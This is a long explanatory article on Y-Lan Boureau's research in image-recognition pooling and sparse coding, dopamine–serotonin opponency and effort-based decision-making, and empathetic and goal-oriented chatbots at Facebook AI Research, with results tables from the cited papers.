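# Y-Lan Boureau: her career in computer vision, neuroscience and conversational AI

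## Education and doctoral research in computer vision, 2002 to 2012

Y-Lan Boureau is a computer scientist who has worked in computer vision, computational neuroscience and conversational AI. She took an engineering degree at École Polytechnique, near Paris, and in 2012 finished a doctorate split between New York University (NYU) and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. She stayed at NYU as a postdoctoral researcher in Nathaniel Daw's group, building models of self-control. According to the Simons Foundation's *Y-Lan Boureau, Ph.D*, she became a Junior Fellow of the foundation in 2014 and resigned the next year to join Facebook. There she moved to work on chatbots, and later on their safety. Her dblp bibliography, *Y-Lan Boureau*, lists papers on dialogue up to 2023.

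According to her CV, from about 2014, Boureau placed first in her stream in the entrance competition for École Polytechnique. She studied computing, mathematics and biology there from 2002 to 2005, then took a research master's in cognitive neuroscience at the École Normale Supérieure. In 2006 she spent six months at a brain-imaging laboratory in Orsay under Christophe Pallier and Stanislas Dehaene, mapping the networks that process syntax. An earlier internship with Peter Dayan in London led to her work on dopamine and serotonin. She began working on computer vision during a seven-month internship at NYU in 2006 and 2007 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, and stayed on for her doctorate.

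Her second adviser was Jean Ponce, of the Willow vision team in Paris. LeCun's group wanted networks to learn their own features from pixels, while Ponce had helped develop the spatial pyramid, the standard framework for systems that relied on hand-designed features. In much of her thesis, Boureau tries to describe both kinds of system in the same terms. Francis Bach, a machine-learning researcher in Paris, co-wrote two of the main papers with her. She also spent four months of 2011 at Google under Samy Bengio, working on a system that labels images using a tree of categories. In 2013, NYU's Courant Institute gave her its Janet Fabri prize for an outstanding computer science thesis.

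### How image recognition worked before deep networks

The task is to assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "beaver" or "kitchen". The programmer starts with example images, each labeled with its correct category. Training automatically adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The classifier is the part of the program that takes in a list of numbers and returns a category.

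Raw pixels make poor input for a classifier, because moving a cat slightly to the left changes almost every one of them. Researchers therefore computed features first. A feature is a number computed from the image that signals the presence of some pattern. Around 2010 a typical system, with the settings that Boureau (2012), in *Learning Hierarchical Feature Extractors For Image Recognition*, used for many of her experiments, ran like this:

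1. Local descriptors. The program takes overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into 128 numbers, which record how strongly edges run in each of eight directions in each of sixteen small cells. This is the SIFT descriptor, which David Lowe designed by hand.
2. Coding. It compares each descriptor with a dictionary of, say, 1,024 typical patterns, and replaces the descriptor with a code: 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern.
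3. Pooling. It summarises each feature's values over a region of the image by one number, usually their average or their maximum. In a spatial pyramid the regions are the whole image, its four quarters and its sixteen sixteenths, so 21 in all.
4. Classification. It strings the 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 pooled numbers together and gives them to a classifier, usually a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the categories.

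Labels entered only at the last step. The dictionary came from unlabelled patches, and people had designed the rest.

The simplest form of coding, hard quantisation, picks the one dictionary pattern nearest to the descriptor and writes a 1 for it and a 0 for all the others. That is crude, since a patch may lie between two patterns or contain pieces of several. Soft quantisation gives every pattern a score according to how close it is. Sparse coding instead describes the input as a combination of a few patterns drawn from a large learned dictionary. For a descriptor x and a dictionary D, the program looks for the code z that minimises

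‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the descriptor and the mixture of patterns meant to reproduce it. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by a weight λ. A larger λ drives more entries to exactly zero. Counting the nonzero entries would express the aim more directly, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in general. The program learns the dictionary D from the same formula, alternating between finding the codes with D fixed and improving D with the codes fixed.

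### Learning features without labels, 2007

Sparse coding is slow because the program has to solve a new minimisation problem for every patch. Boureau's first papers, three of them in 2007 with LeCun and his student Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, belong to a line of work that avoids this by training a second component, an encoder, to predict the code in a single pass. The training needs no labels. A decoder reconstructs the patch from the code, and the program uses the size of the error to adjust both parts.

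*Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*, by Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, was the most ambitious of the three papers that concerned whole objects. Its encoder slides each filter (a small template) across an image patch, keeps the largest response and notes its position. The responses form a code that describes what is in the patch, while the positions record where it is. The decoder needs both, but a classifier can use the code alone and so ignore small shifts. In a toy test on images of two crossed bars, the four filters learned to detect the four possible orientations, which an ordinary network trained to copy its input failed to do. The team then trained a second level in the same way on the output of the first.

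On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories plus a background class, the learned features gave 54% accuracy from 30 labelled images per category. A nearly identical neural network (layers of simple units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training) that learned from labels alone reached only 20%. It had memorised the training images and classified all of them correctly. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the learned features, because the two systems also used different final classifiers. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier on the same learned features also reached only about 20%.

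A test on handwritten digits separates the causes better. With 300 labelled digits, the network trained only on labels had an error rate of 10.6%. Leaving its lower layers at random values and training only the top cut the error rate to 8.5%, and training the lower layers without labels cut it to 7.2%. So more than half of the gain came from not training the lower layers on so few labels, and the rest came from what those layers learned without labels. With all 60,000 labels, the advantage disappeared.

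Hand-designed descriptors were still ahead on Caltech-101, where the best published system reached 66.2%. Ranzato and colleagues expected that lead to shrink as datasets grew.

### Taking the pipeline apart, 2010

Boureau then studied the recognition systems that were performing best. Research groups had been changing one component at a time, which made it hard to tell which component was responsible for the gains. *Learning Mid-Level Features for Recognition* (2010), which she wrote with Bach, LeCun and Ponce, compares combinations of these components. The tests used two image collections, Caltech-101 and 15-Scenes, which has 15 kinds of place with 200 to 400 images each. The figures below come from the version of the study in Boureau's thesis. They are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten random splits of the images, with 30 training images per category for Caltech-101 and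 100 for 15-Scenes.

| Coding | Classifier | Caltech-101, average | Caltech-101, maximum | Scenes, average | Scenes, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quantisation | linear | 51.4 | 64.3 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Hard quantisation | intersection | 64.2 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Soft quantisation | linear | 57.9 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 81.4 |
| Soft quantisation | intersection | 66.1 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
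| Sparse coding | linear | 61.3 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 83.1 |
| Sparse coding | intersection | 70.3 | 71.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |

A linear classifier multiplies each pooled number by a weight and adds up the results. The intersection version compares two images by taking the smaller of their two values for each feature and adding these up. It can draw curved boundaries but takes more computation.

Sparse coding outperforms soft quantisation, and soft outperforms hard, in every column. With a linear classifier on Caltech-101, replacing hard quantisation with sparse coding gains 9.9 points, while keeping hard quantisation and replacing average pooling with max pooling gains 12.9. The larger gain from pooling is surprising because researchers had put most of their effort into coding. The advantage of max pooling nearly vanishes with the intersection classifier, though, and for hard quantisation on Scenes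 it reverses slightly.

Two smaller findings also concerned details that few people had thought important. Sampling descriptors more densely and coding neighbouring ones jointly raised the best Caltech-101 result to 75.7%, the highest at the time for a system with a single type of descriptor, but made almost no difference on Scenes. Using sparse coding mattered more than training the dictionary for it. In a test with 200 patterns and 15 training images per category, accuracy rose from 55.9% with hard quantisation to 60.7% with sparse coding on the same dictionary, and to 61.7% with a dictionary trained for sparse coding.

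### Why take the maximum?

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (2010), Boureau, Ponce and LeCun tried to explain the pooling result with a deliberately simple model. In it, a single feature is either on or off at each of P locations, and is on with probability a, independently at each. They acknowledge that real patches are not independent, since neighbours resemble each other, but the model gives exact formulas.

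The average over the pool has mean a and variance a(1 − a)/P. If the feature is more common in one class of images than in another, the distance between the two class means stays the same as the pool grows, while the noise around each mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, so adding locations always makes the classes easier to tell apart.

The maximum is 1 if the feature is on anywhere and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 − (1 − a)^P. Here the distance between the classes first grows with P and then shrinks, because in a big enough pool the feature appears in nearly every image of either class. The noise also changes with P and is greatest when the maximum is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

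Suppose a is 0.01 in one class and 0.001 in the other. With P = 100, the maximum has means of about 0.63 and 0.10, a gap sixty times as wide as the average's gap of 0.009. But the maximum is also much noisier, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily make the classes easier to separate. Boureau and colleagues measure separability by dividing the difference in means by the sum of the two standard deviations. The maximum and the average score almost the same, at 0.695 and 0.686. With P = 500, the average scores higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.05 for the maximum.

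By the paper's measure, averaging therefore does better in this example once the pool is large. For the maximum to do better, the feature's probabilities must differ more between the two classes. One case plotted in the paper has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, and with P = 300 the paper's formulas give about 2.39 for the maximum and 1.57 for the average. The model therefore predicts that the maximum suits rare features, especially those that are far rarer in one class than in the other, but that it can do worse if the pool is too big. The best pool size should also grow with the size of the dictionary, because under hard quantisation each of K patterns is active at an average of one location in K.

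The experiments support much of this. When the team pooled over the whole image, with 256 patterns and hard quantisation, average pooling beat max pooling on Scenes by 69.8% to 63.5%, and the two were about level on Caltech-101. In the larger comparison, however, max pooling clearly won.

The bigger comparison used a pyramid, which partly explains the difference, because the pyramid's smaller regions give max pooling smaller pools and several noisy estimates instead of one. In her thesis, Boureau isolates this effect by shuffling the locations before pooling, so that the regions of a two-level pyramid hold random patches and carry no information about position. On Caltech-101, adding the smaller pools still improved max pooling from 26.2% to 33.1%, while average pooling fell from 31.7% to 29.5%.

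The shape of the pooling function also affects accuracy. If m is the measured average, one can compute 1 − (1 − m)^P and treat P as a setting to tune. With whole-image pooling, this smoothed maximum reached 72.6% on Scenes and 42.0% on Caltech-101, better than either the plain average or the plain maximum. It contains no more information than the average, but it stretches the difference between "absent" and "present a little" and squashes the difference between "present" and "present a lot", which a linear classifier cannot do. This probably also explains why the maximum helped the intersection classifier so little, since that classifier can already produce curved decision boundaries.

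Sparse codes have continuous values, and the version of the model for such values does not explain why taking their maximum worked better than averaging them on Caltech-101. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest clutter as a cause. Photographs of the same object contain different amounts of background, which shifts their averages and makes classes harder to separate, but weak background responses seldom change the maximum. They supported this with a simulation using 500 patches per image, in which varying the amount of clutter made the averages of two classes overlap while the maxima stayed separate. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring clutter in real photographs. Sanchez, Perronnin and de Campos (2011) drew on this explanation when they set out to address two sources of variance in averages, limited sampling and varying background, with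 their own method.

*Ask the locals* (2011), for which Nicolas Le Roux joined the team, changed which values a system pools together. Earlier systems pooled all the patches within a region of the image, however different they looked. The new method first sorts the patches into groups of similar appearance, then pools each group separately within each region. With a dictionary of 256 patterns and 128 groups, this raised accuracy on Caltech-101 from 70.5% to 76.7%, but made the final description 128 times as long.

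### What replaced the pipeline

In her thesis, Boureau treats the hand-designed pipeline as a kind of layered network. She shows that SIFT amounts to a sparse code of edge directions followed by pooling, so a full system codes and pools twice. She then added a third round, using a second learned layer. On the Scenes dataset, with 256 patterns in the first learned layer and 1,024 in the second, accuracy was 82.6% with the first layer alone, 75.4% with the second alone and 83.0% with both. The gain over the first layer alone was within the noise. Boureau kept to one learned layer from then on, and noted that most deep models in realistic use had three layers or fewer.

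A month later, in October 2012, AlexNet, a network with eight trained layers, won the ImageNet recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed descriptors. Training adjusted all of AlexNet's layers together to reduce classification errors at the output. The extra layer in Boureau's test had learned only to reconstruct its input, from a few thousand images at most, which is a likely reason it added nothing.

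Some work from the same years had gone partway in this direction. *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet, Boureau and colleagues, 2010) trained sparse features over large image windows instead of isolated patches, so that the dictionary no longer filled up with shifted copies of the same pattern. *Learnable Pooling Regions for Image Classification* (2013) used the labels to learn the pooling regions along with the classifier. But within a few years most researchers had dropped the separate stages and trained the whole network at once.

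The 2007 forecast about larger datasets was half right. Learned features overtook hand-designed ones, but they were trained with labels, using the same method that had scored 20% on Caltech-101. SIFT and sparse coding largely disappeared from image recognition. AlexNet also used max pooling, which LeCun's group had been using in its networks since 2007.

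## Research on dopamine, serotonin and self-control, 2005 to 2015

Boureau's work on the brain began before her doctorate in computer vision and continued after it. In 2005 she spent four months at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit under Peter Dayan, a theorist who uses ideas from machine learning to explain how animals choose. According to her CV, she modelled how the brain's reward and punishment systems interact, and École Polytechnique gave her a prize for the work. She and Dayan returned to the subject in a long review, published online in September 2010 and in print in January 2011, while she was still a doctoral student.

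Boureau began postdoctoral work in Nathaniel Daw's group in 2012, which led to a second review in 2015. Her Simons fellowship, scheduled to run from 2014 to 2017, helped fund it. Both reviews reinterpret other researchers' experiments and report no new ones.

### Three ways of choosing

Dopamine and serotonin are neuromodulators, brain chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. Dopamine has a well-established link with reward. Serotonin's role is less clear, partly because it acts on at least 14 types of receptor. One old idea, called opponency, is that the two systems push behaviour in opposite directions. A practical reason to expect something like this is that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a single group of neurons would struggle to cover a scale from very bad to very good. Two opposed groups could split the scale between them.

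*Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010) starts with the choices that dopamine and serotonin influence. Its example is an animal in a maze where some rooms hold food and others hold dangers. The animal can choose an exit in three ways.

In goal-directed control, an animal uses a mental map to work out where each exit leads, what it would find there and where it could go next. This makes good use of limited experience, and the animal can change its plan as soon as it is no longer hungry. But working through long paths takes a lot of computation.

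Habitual control does without the map. The animal stores a value for each room and corrects it using the prediction error, which in its simplest form is

δ = r + V(next room) − V(this room)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received and V is a stored value. Suppose the animal values its present room at 3 and walks, without finding any food, into a room that it values at 5. The error is +2, so it raises its estimate for the first room. The animal can choose quickly this way but learns slowly. If its environment changes, the stored values stay out of date until it has experienced the change.

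In Pavlovian control, evolution has fixed the response in advance. Animals approach signs of food, and they freeze or flee at signs of danger. This saves them from learning about predators by trial and error, but sometimes the built-in response is wrong. In omission experiments, the experimenter withholds food whenever the animal makes its automatic approach. Animals find it hard to hold back, even though they lose the food by approaching.

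### From one axis to two

In 2002, Daw, Sham Kakade and Dayan had proposed a precise version of opponency. It distinguished short bursts of activity from the slowly changing baseline, and gave each chemical one role in the bursts and another in the baseline. Boureau and Dayan changed most of these roles.

| Signal | 2002 model | 2010 review |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine bursts | prediction error for reward | the same, with escape to safety counting as a reward |
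| Serotonin bursts | prediction error for punishment | possibly the same, but with little direct evidence |
| Dopamine baseline | average punishment | average reward and avoidable punishment, which make the animal more vigorous |
| Serotonin baseline | average reward | probably average punishment, which makes the animal quieter |

The baseline roles of dopamine and serotonin in the 2002 model seem reversed, because the team assigned long-run average reward to serotonin, dopamine's opponent. They did so because, in models that maximise reward per unit of time, the learner subtracts this average from each new reward, so the average counteracts the dopamine burst. By 2010, Boureau and Dayan thought the brain could do the subtraction in other ways.

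They also had broader reasons for calling the old account "not tenable". It covered habits but not Pavlovian responses, and it treated reward and punishment as symmetrical, even though an animal that learns to find food keeps getting food, while one that learns to avoid shocks stops getting them.

New experiments were also separating whether an outcome is good or bad from whether the animal has to act or hold still, which the model had treated as one thing. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about...* (Lan and Browning, 2022) describes a 2009 experiment in which volunteers normally responded more slowly when they faced punishment than when they could earn a reward. Lowering their serotonin removed this slowing but did not change their general ability to withhold a response. Serotonin seemed to matter for the combination of punishment and inhibition,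 which a single scale from bad to good cannot represent.

Boureau and Dayan therefore drew two axes, one from punishment to reward and the other from inhibition to action. The axes are separate in principle but linked in practice, because an animal usually has to act to get a reward, whereas keeping still is often the best response to a distant threat. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, seem to have this link built in, with one pathway joining reward to action and another joining punishment to inhibition. Learning is easy when a task fits the link and harder when it doesn't, as when an animal has to run to escape a shock or wait quietly for food.

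To explain how animals manage to escape at all, Boureau and Dayan let the zero point of the reward scale move. If an animal expects a shock worth −5, reaching a neutral place worth 0 is an improvement of 5, which the brain can treat as a reward. Dopamine can then reinforce the escape just as it reinforces finding food. The whole episode must still count as bad, or animals would seek out shocks for the relief, so the reward for reaching safety should never exceed the original threat.

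Some drug experiments fit this well. Rats on dopamine-blocking drugs failed to learn to escape at a warning signal. Once off the drugs, they slowly began to escape, even though the experimenters had stopped the shocks. They had apparently learned without dopamine that the signal was bad, but needed dopamine to learn what to do about it. A later review, *Safety out of control*, describes experiments in which two animals received shocks but only one could control them. After an hour, dopamine in a reward region appeared to be raised in the animal with control and lowered in its partner. If safety works as a reward, only the animal that can reach it should get the extra dopamine.

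Boureau and Dayan acknowledged evidence that did not fit their account. Inescapable shock raises dopamine in part of the prefrontal cortex, though their account would predict no rise there. They suggested that this may happen only while the animal is learning that it has no control. Some serotonin receptors reduce dopamine release and others increase it. Mice without serotonin in the brain learn some kinds of fear better than normal mice, so serotonin cannot be essential for all learning about punishment. Their account was also hard to combine with a rival theory, in which serotonin makes animals more patient for delayed rewards, and they could say little about how either chemical affects goal-directed control.

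### What later recordings found

The review ended with a call for much finer measurements of serotonin. Most of the brain's serotonin neurons sit in the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, where their electrical signals are hard to tell apart from those of other cells. In *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015) solved this by giving the serotonin neurons of mice a light-sensitive protein, then identifying them by their firing in response to flashes of light. Thirsty mice learned that one smell predicted water and another predicted a puff of air in the face. The trials were grouped in blocks of ten of the same kind.

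Of the 29 serotonin neurons in the main experiment, 22 fired more after the air puff, as one would expect of a punishment signal, but 15 also fired more at the smell that predicted water. Seven neurons had a higher resting rate during the reward blocks and five during the punishment blocks, which fits neither the role proposed for serotonin in 2002 nor the one that replaced it. None of the 28 dopamine neurons changed its resting rate between blocks, which counts against the idea that this rate tracks average reward. Dopamine does still seem to affect vigour. Lan and Browning describe a study in which people responded faster when rewards had been plentiful, and L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, strengthened the effect.

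In *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (2017), Matias, Lottem and colleagues trained mice for about two weeks to associate different smells with water, nothing or an air puff, then swapped the outcomes. Dopamine neurons became more active when the result was better than expected and less active when it was worse. Serotonin neurons became more active both when water arrived unexpectedly and when expected water failed to arrive. This looks more like a response to surprise than a signal that results are worse than expected, though the serotonin neurons' response to air puffs hardly depended on what the mouse expected.

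In a separate test, the team silenced serotonin neurons with a drug. The mice took longer to stop licking at smells that no longer brought water, but learned about newly rewarding smells at the normal speed. This fits Boureau and Dayan's action axis fairly well, since serotonin helped stop an action. Matias and colleagues kept a revised form of opponency. Serotonin neurons updated their responses to the smells more slowly than dopamine neurons did, so when a smell lost its value, the serotonin response would outlast the dopamine response and help suppress the old habit.

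Drug studies also provided evidence against simple opponency. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, including Dayan, compared L-DOPA with citalopram, a drug that raises serotonin, and found that the two affected action learning differently but not in opposite ways (*Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, 2013).

The best evidence in favour came from Stanford. Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, bred mice in which they could observe and control both systems at once. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine release rose and serotonin release fell in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward learning. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine 'gas pedal' and serotonin 'brake' team up to accelerate learning*, blunting the dopamine response while stimulating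 serotonin neurons stopped mice from learning a simple association, whereas interfering with one system alone only weakened their performance. Stanford's own account, Weiler's *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, makes a stronger claim, that restoring just one of the two signals was not enough for the mice to learn. Given a choice of places, mice preferred the one where they received a dopamine boost and a serotonin dip together.

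The combined interference also made mice drink less sugar water, so part of the effect may be that they enjoyed the reward less. The result need not contradict the earlier recordings, because serotonin could fall in one part of the brain and rise elsewhere. Cohen's and Matias's teams measured serotonin neurons where they originate, while the Stanford team measured the activity of their fibres at one destination.

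Robert Malenka, who led the Stanford work, told The Transmitter that he doubted it had revealed a general principle. There is already some disagreement about where the opposition takes place. In *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward*, Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018) traced serotonin's restraining effect to the area where dopamine neurons originate and found no such effect through the nucleus accumbens. However, they studied how animals work for rewards, not how they learn associations. A follow-up from the Stanford project, published in 2026, identifies a pathway in the reward circuitry through which the two chemicals have opposing effects on behaviour, according to Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department. Dayan said the 2025 result "partially recapitulates" the 2002 proposal, which he and Boureau had given up.

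### Deciding how to decide

In Daw's group, Boureau turned to the question of how much effort a decision is worth. In *Deciding How To Decide* (2015), Boureau, Peter Sokol-Hessner (also at NYU) and Daw ask why intelligent people procrastinate and eat badly when they know better. They argue that giving in can be reasonable once one accounts for the effort that thinking and restraint take. They use the term "meta-decision" for a decision about how to decide, such as whether to deliberate or follow a habit.

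One laboratory test of self-control measures how long people will keep a hand in icy water. They may be paid for leaving it in, but they have to keep suppressing the automatic urge to pull it out, and this takes attention that they can't use for anything else. The opportunity cost is the value of what they could have done with that attention.

Nobody can list every alternative, so Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain instead keeps a running average of the rewards it receives per unit of time. The higher this average, the more reward a person forgoes with each second of delay. Suppose that deliberating earns 2 units more than following a habit but takes 3 seconds longer. If the average is 0.5 units per second, the lost reward is 1.5 units and deliberating is better by 0.5. If the average is 1 unit per second, the lost reward is 3 units and following the habit is better by 1. The two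 options are equal at two-thirds of a unit per second. The same person facing the same choice can therefore sensibly deliberate on one occasion and act on habit on another.

This example assumes that the person already knows how much deliberating will gain, which in real life is hard to know without deliberating. Here Boureau and colleagues propose a second shortcut, controllability, meaning how far one's actions determine what happens. One way to measure it is to subtract the value of a random action from the value of the best one. If three possible actions pay 4, 5 and 6, a careful choice gains only 1 over a random one. If they pay 0, 5 and 10, it gains 5. The rough rule is then

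net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

They call this a "cartoon summary". To apply it, one has to multiply average reward by the time that control takes, as in the example above, because controllability is an amount of reward and average reward is an amount per second.

The approach accounts for some familiar results. A rat trained for a long time to press a lever for food may keep pressing after the experimenter has made the food repellent, because the habit has been reliable for so long that checking it no longer seems worth the time. In learned helplessness, animals that have received inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks that they could avoid. They may have concluded that controllability is low, meaning that their actions make little difference, so effort seems wasted.

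Boureau and colleagues also apply the idea to ego depletion, the reported finding that people show less self-control after a demanding task. The usual explanation was that such a task uses up a limited supply of willpower. They suggest that people may instead be revising their estimates of the drawbacks or benefits of effort. The finding has since become doubtful, because a replication project in 23 laboratories, published in 2016, found almost no effect.

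The review sets out several limits of the theory. The theory compares a task with the average reward, which ignores investments that bring benefits later, such as training an employee who is doing badly. It also treats effort as all or nothing, though people can work half-heartedly. Many experiments on human effort do not pay participants by performance, which makes both the burden and the benefits of effort hard to measure. The theory also describes fatigue more than it explains it, because it does not account for why effort should come to seem more burdensome, or less useful, as a task goes on.

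Some of the evidence that Lan and Browning collect supports the general approach. People rely more on habit when their mental resources are stretched or when accuracy brings little reward. The link with dopamine is less clear. If dopamine signals average reward, as the 2010 review proposed, then raising it should make time seem more valuable and push people towards habit. But in one experiment L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, made people rely more on goal-directed control. Another study found that people whose brains made more dopamine were more willing to do a hard memory task for extra money, apparently because they gave more weight to the benefits of effort. Dopamine may therefore increase both the perceived value of time and the weight people give to the benefits of effort, and neither review offers a way to tell which effect will be stronger.

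## Building chatbots at Facebook AI Research, from 2015

In 2015 Boureau joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York. Her former adviser Yann LeCun had become the laboratory's founding director in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025). Facebook's parent company became Meta in 2021, and FAIR now stands for Fundamental AI Research. Most of the papers she co-wrote there are about chatbots, and Jason Weston, another FAIR researcher, co-wrote most of those.

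### Booking a table

Programmers of digital assistants at the time mostly relied on slot-filling. For a restaurant assistant, they defined a form with blanks for the cuisine, place and price, then wrote code to fill each blank from the user's messages. This works reliably, but programmers have to repeat the work for every new subject. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns the conversation so far into a reply without hand-written rules. Such models were doing fairly well at small talk, but small talk is hard to score, and it was unclear whether they could complete practical tasks.

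In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) built a set of tests for methods that learn goal-oriented dialogue. They chose restaurant booking because hand-written systems already handled it well, so the tests would expose weaknesses in the learning methods. For each of five tasks, a simulator produced 1,000 training conversations by combining 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the bot with entries from a restaurant database. For a sixth task, the team converted real conversations between people and an existing booking system.

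Their end-to-end model was a memory network, which stores the earlier messages and looks up the ones that matter for the next reply. It turns each stored message into a list of numbers mᵢ and the user's latest message into a list q. It then works as follows:

1. It compares q with every stored message and gives each a weight, pᵢ = softmax(q · mᵢ). The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, with most of the weight on the closest matches.
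2. It adds the weighted messages to q, so that q becomes q + R Σ pᵢmᵢ, where R is a table of numbers set by training.
3. It repeats the first two steps with the new q, up to three or four times in the best versions.
4. It scores every candidate reply against the final q and picks the best. In the simulated tasks there were 4,212 candidates.

The network therefore chose its replies from a list instead of writing them. The last two columns of the table are for a version that also marks when a word in a candidate reply matches a database entry mentioned earlier, and the type of entry (a phone number, for example). All figures are percentages.

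| Task | Replies correct | Whole conversations correct | Replies, with type marks | Conversations, with type marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for missing details, then search | 99.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Change the search | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| 3. Offer restaurants, best-rated first | 74.9 | 2.0 | 74.9 | 0 |
| 4. Give the phone number or address | 59.5 | 3.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5. All of these in one conversation | 96.1 | 49.4 | 93.4 | 19.7 |
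| 6. Real conversations | 41.1 | 0 | 41.0 | 0 |

The network learned to identify which details were missing without being given a form to fill in. It failed when it had to use the search results. Task 4 was hard because training gives similar words similar numbers, which helps with synonyms but makes phone numbers hard to tell apart. The type marks solved this problem, but nothing the team tried taught the network to offer restaurants in the right order.

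Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Conversations in task 5 have 18 bot messages on average. If each message is right 96.1% of the time, independently of the others, all 18 will be right in about 49% of conversations, almost exactly what the team measured. When the test conversations used cuisines and places that had not appeared in training, neither version completed any conversations in task 5.

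Hand-written rules scored 100% on the first five tasks, since the simulator follows rules. On the real conversations, the team's 28 rules got only 33.3% of replies right, fewer than the network did. The team also used about 4,000 chats from a booking service with human operators, where the network put the right reply among its top ten only 16.7% of the time. But the methods ranked in much the same order on real and simulated conversations, which suggests that the artificial tasks were a reasonable guide. Other researchers soon used the tasks too, for example in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016).

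### Teaching a chatbot to sympathise

Boureau's next major project was on open-domain chatbots, which are meant to converse on any subject. Researchers trained them on huge collections of online discussion, where people are often callous. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), Hannah Rashkin, Eric Michael Smith, Margaret Li and Boureau set out to measure and improve how such programs respond to someone's feelings. Rashkin, of the University of Washington, did the work as an intern at FAIR. Boureau was listed last, a position that often goes to the senior researcher on a project.

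The team hired 810 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker picked one of 32 emotion labels, from "joyful" and "proud" to "ashamed" and "devastated", and wrote one to three sentences about a time when they had felt that way. Because workers might have kept choosing the same few labels, the team soon limited them to the least-used ones. The team then put workers in pairs for two short chats. In each chat, the speaker talked about their situation and the listener responded without seeing the label or the written description. The resulting dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 conversations with an average of 4.3 messages each.

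The models took the listener's part. Some chose a reply from a list, as the memory network had done. Others wrote a reply one word at a time, using a language model, a network trained to predict the next word from the words so far. Both kinds were Transformers, a type of network that had recently proved good at translation, and both had first learned from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. The team then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, in this case EmpatheticDialogues.

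Raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 on whether they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, with at least 100 ratings per model. The human listeners' replies scored 4.19.

| Model | Reddit training, Reddit replies | Reddit training, replies from the new dataset | Fine-tuned on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses replies, small network | 2.82 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| Chooses replies, larger network (BERT) | 3.06 | 3.43 | 3.71 |
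| Writes replies | 2.31 | does not apply | 3.25 |

Fine-tuning helped every model. It took an hour on one processor for the model that wrote its replies, which had needed two days on 32 processors for its Reddit training. For the models that chose replies, more than half of the gain came before any fine-tuning, from having kinder sentences to choose from.

Another experiment makes it harder to say what the models had learned. The team used a separate program to guess the speaker's emotion from each message, then added the guess to the front of the text. This raised the BERT model's score from 3.71 to 3.93. Adding a guess at the topic instead, from a program trained on old internet newsgroups, raised it to 4.03. The difference is within the margin of error, so emotion labels were no more useful than topic labels. Topic labels could also lead to bad replies. With one attached, the model that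 wrote its own replies answered "I'm glad to hear that" to a speaker who mentioned that someone had come to the door with a gun.

The dataset has stayed in use longer than the models. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) used it to classify the ways people show empathy, because almost all of its dialogues are empathetic and most contain nothing toxic. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) still trained models on it.

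### Blending the skills

FAIR now had separate datasets for different conversational skills. EmpatheticDialogues covered empathy, Wizard of Wikipedia covered discussing a topic with knowledge, and ConvAI2 covered getting to know someone, with each speaker playing a character described in a few sentences. A good conversation needs all three skills, and *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) looked at how to combine them. Boureau was the last of its five authors.

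A single model trained on all three datasets learned to treat any character description as a cue for personal chat, because only the ConvAI2 conversations began with one. In tests where every conversation included a description, the model took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2 and 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. When the team added a character and a topic to all the training conversations, the shares became 38.9% and 29.4%.

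The team also collected a new dataset, Blended Skill Talk, with 4,819 training conversations and about 2,000 more for validation and testing. To stop people from settling into one style, the team showed one of the two speakers three suggested replies at each turn, each from a model trained on a different skill. These speakers used a suggestion about a fifth of the time. In over 70% of the conversations they labelled, workers found at least three of these four elements: knowledge, empathy, personal events and personal background.

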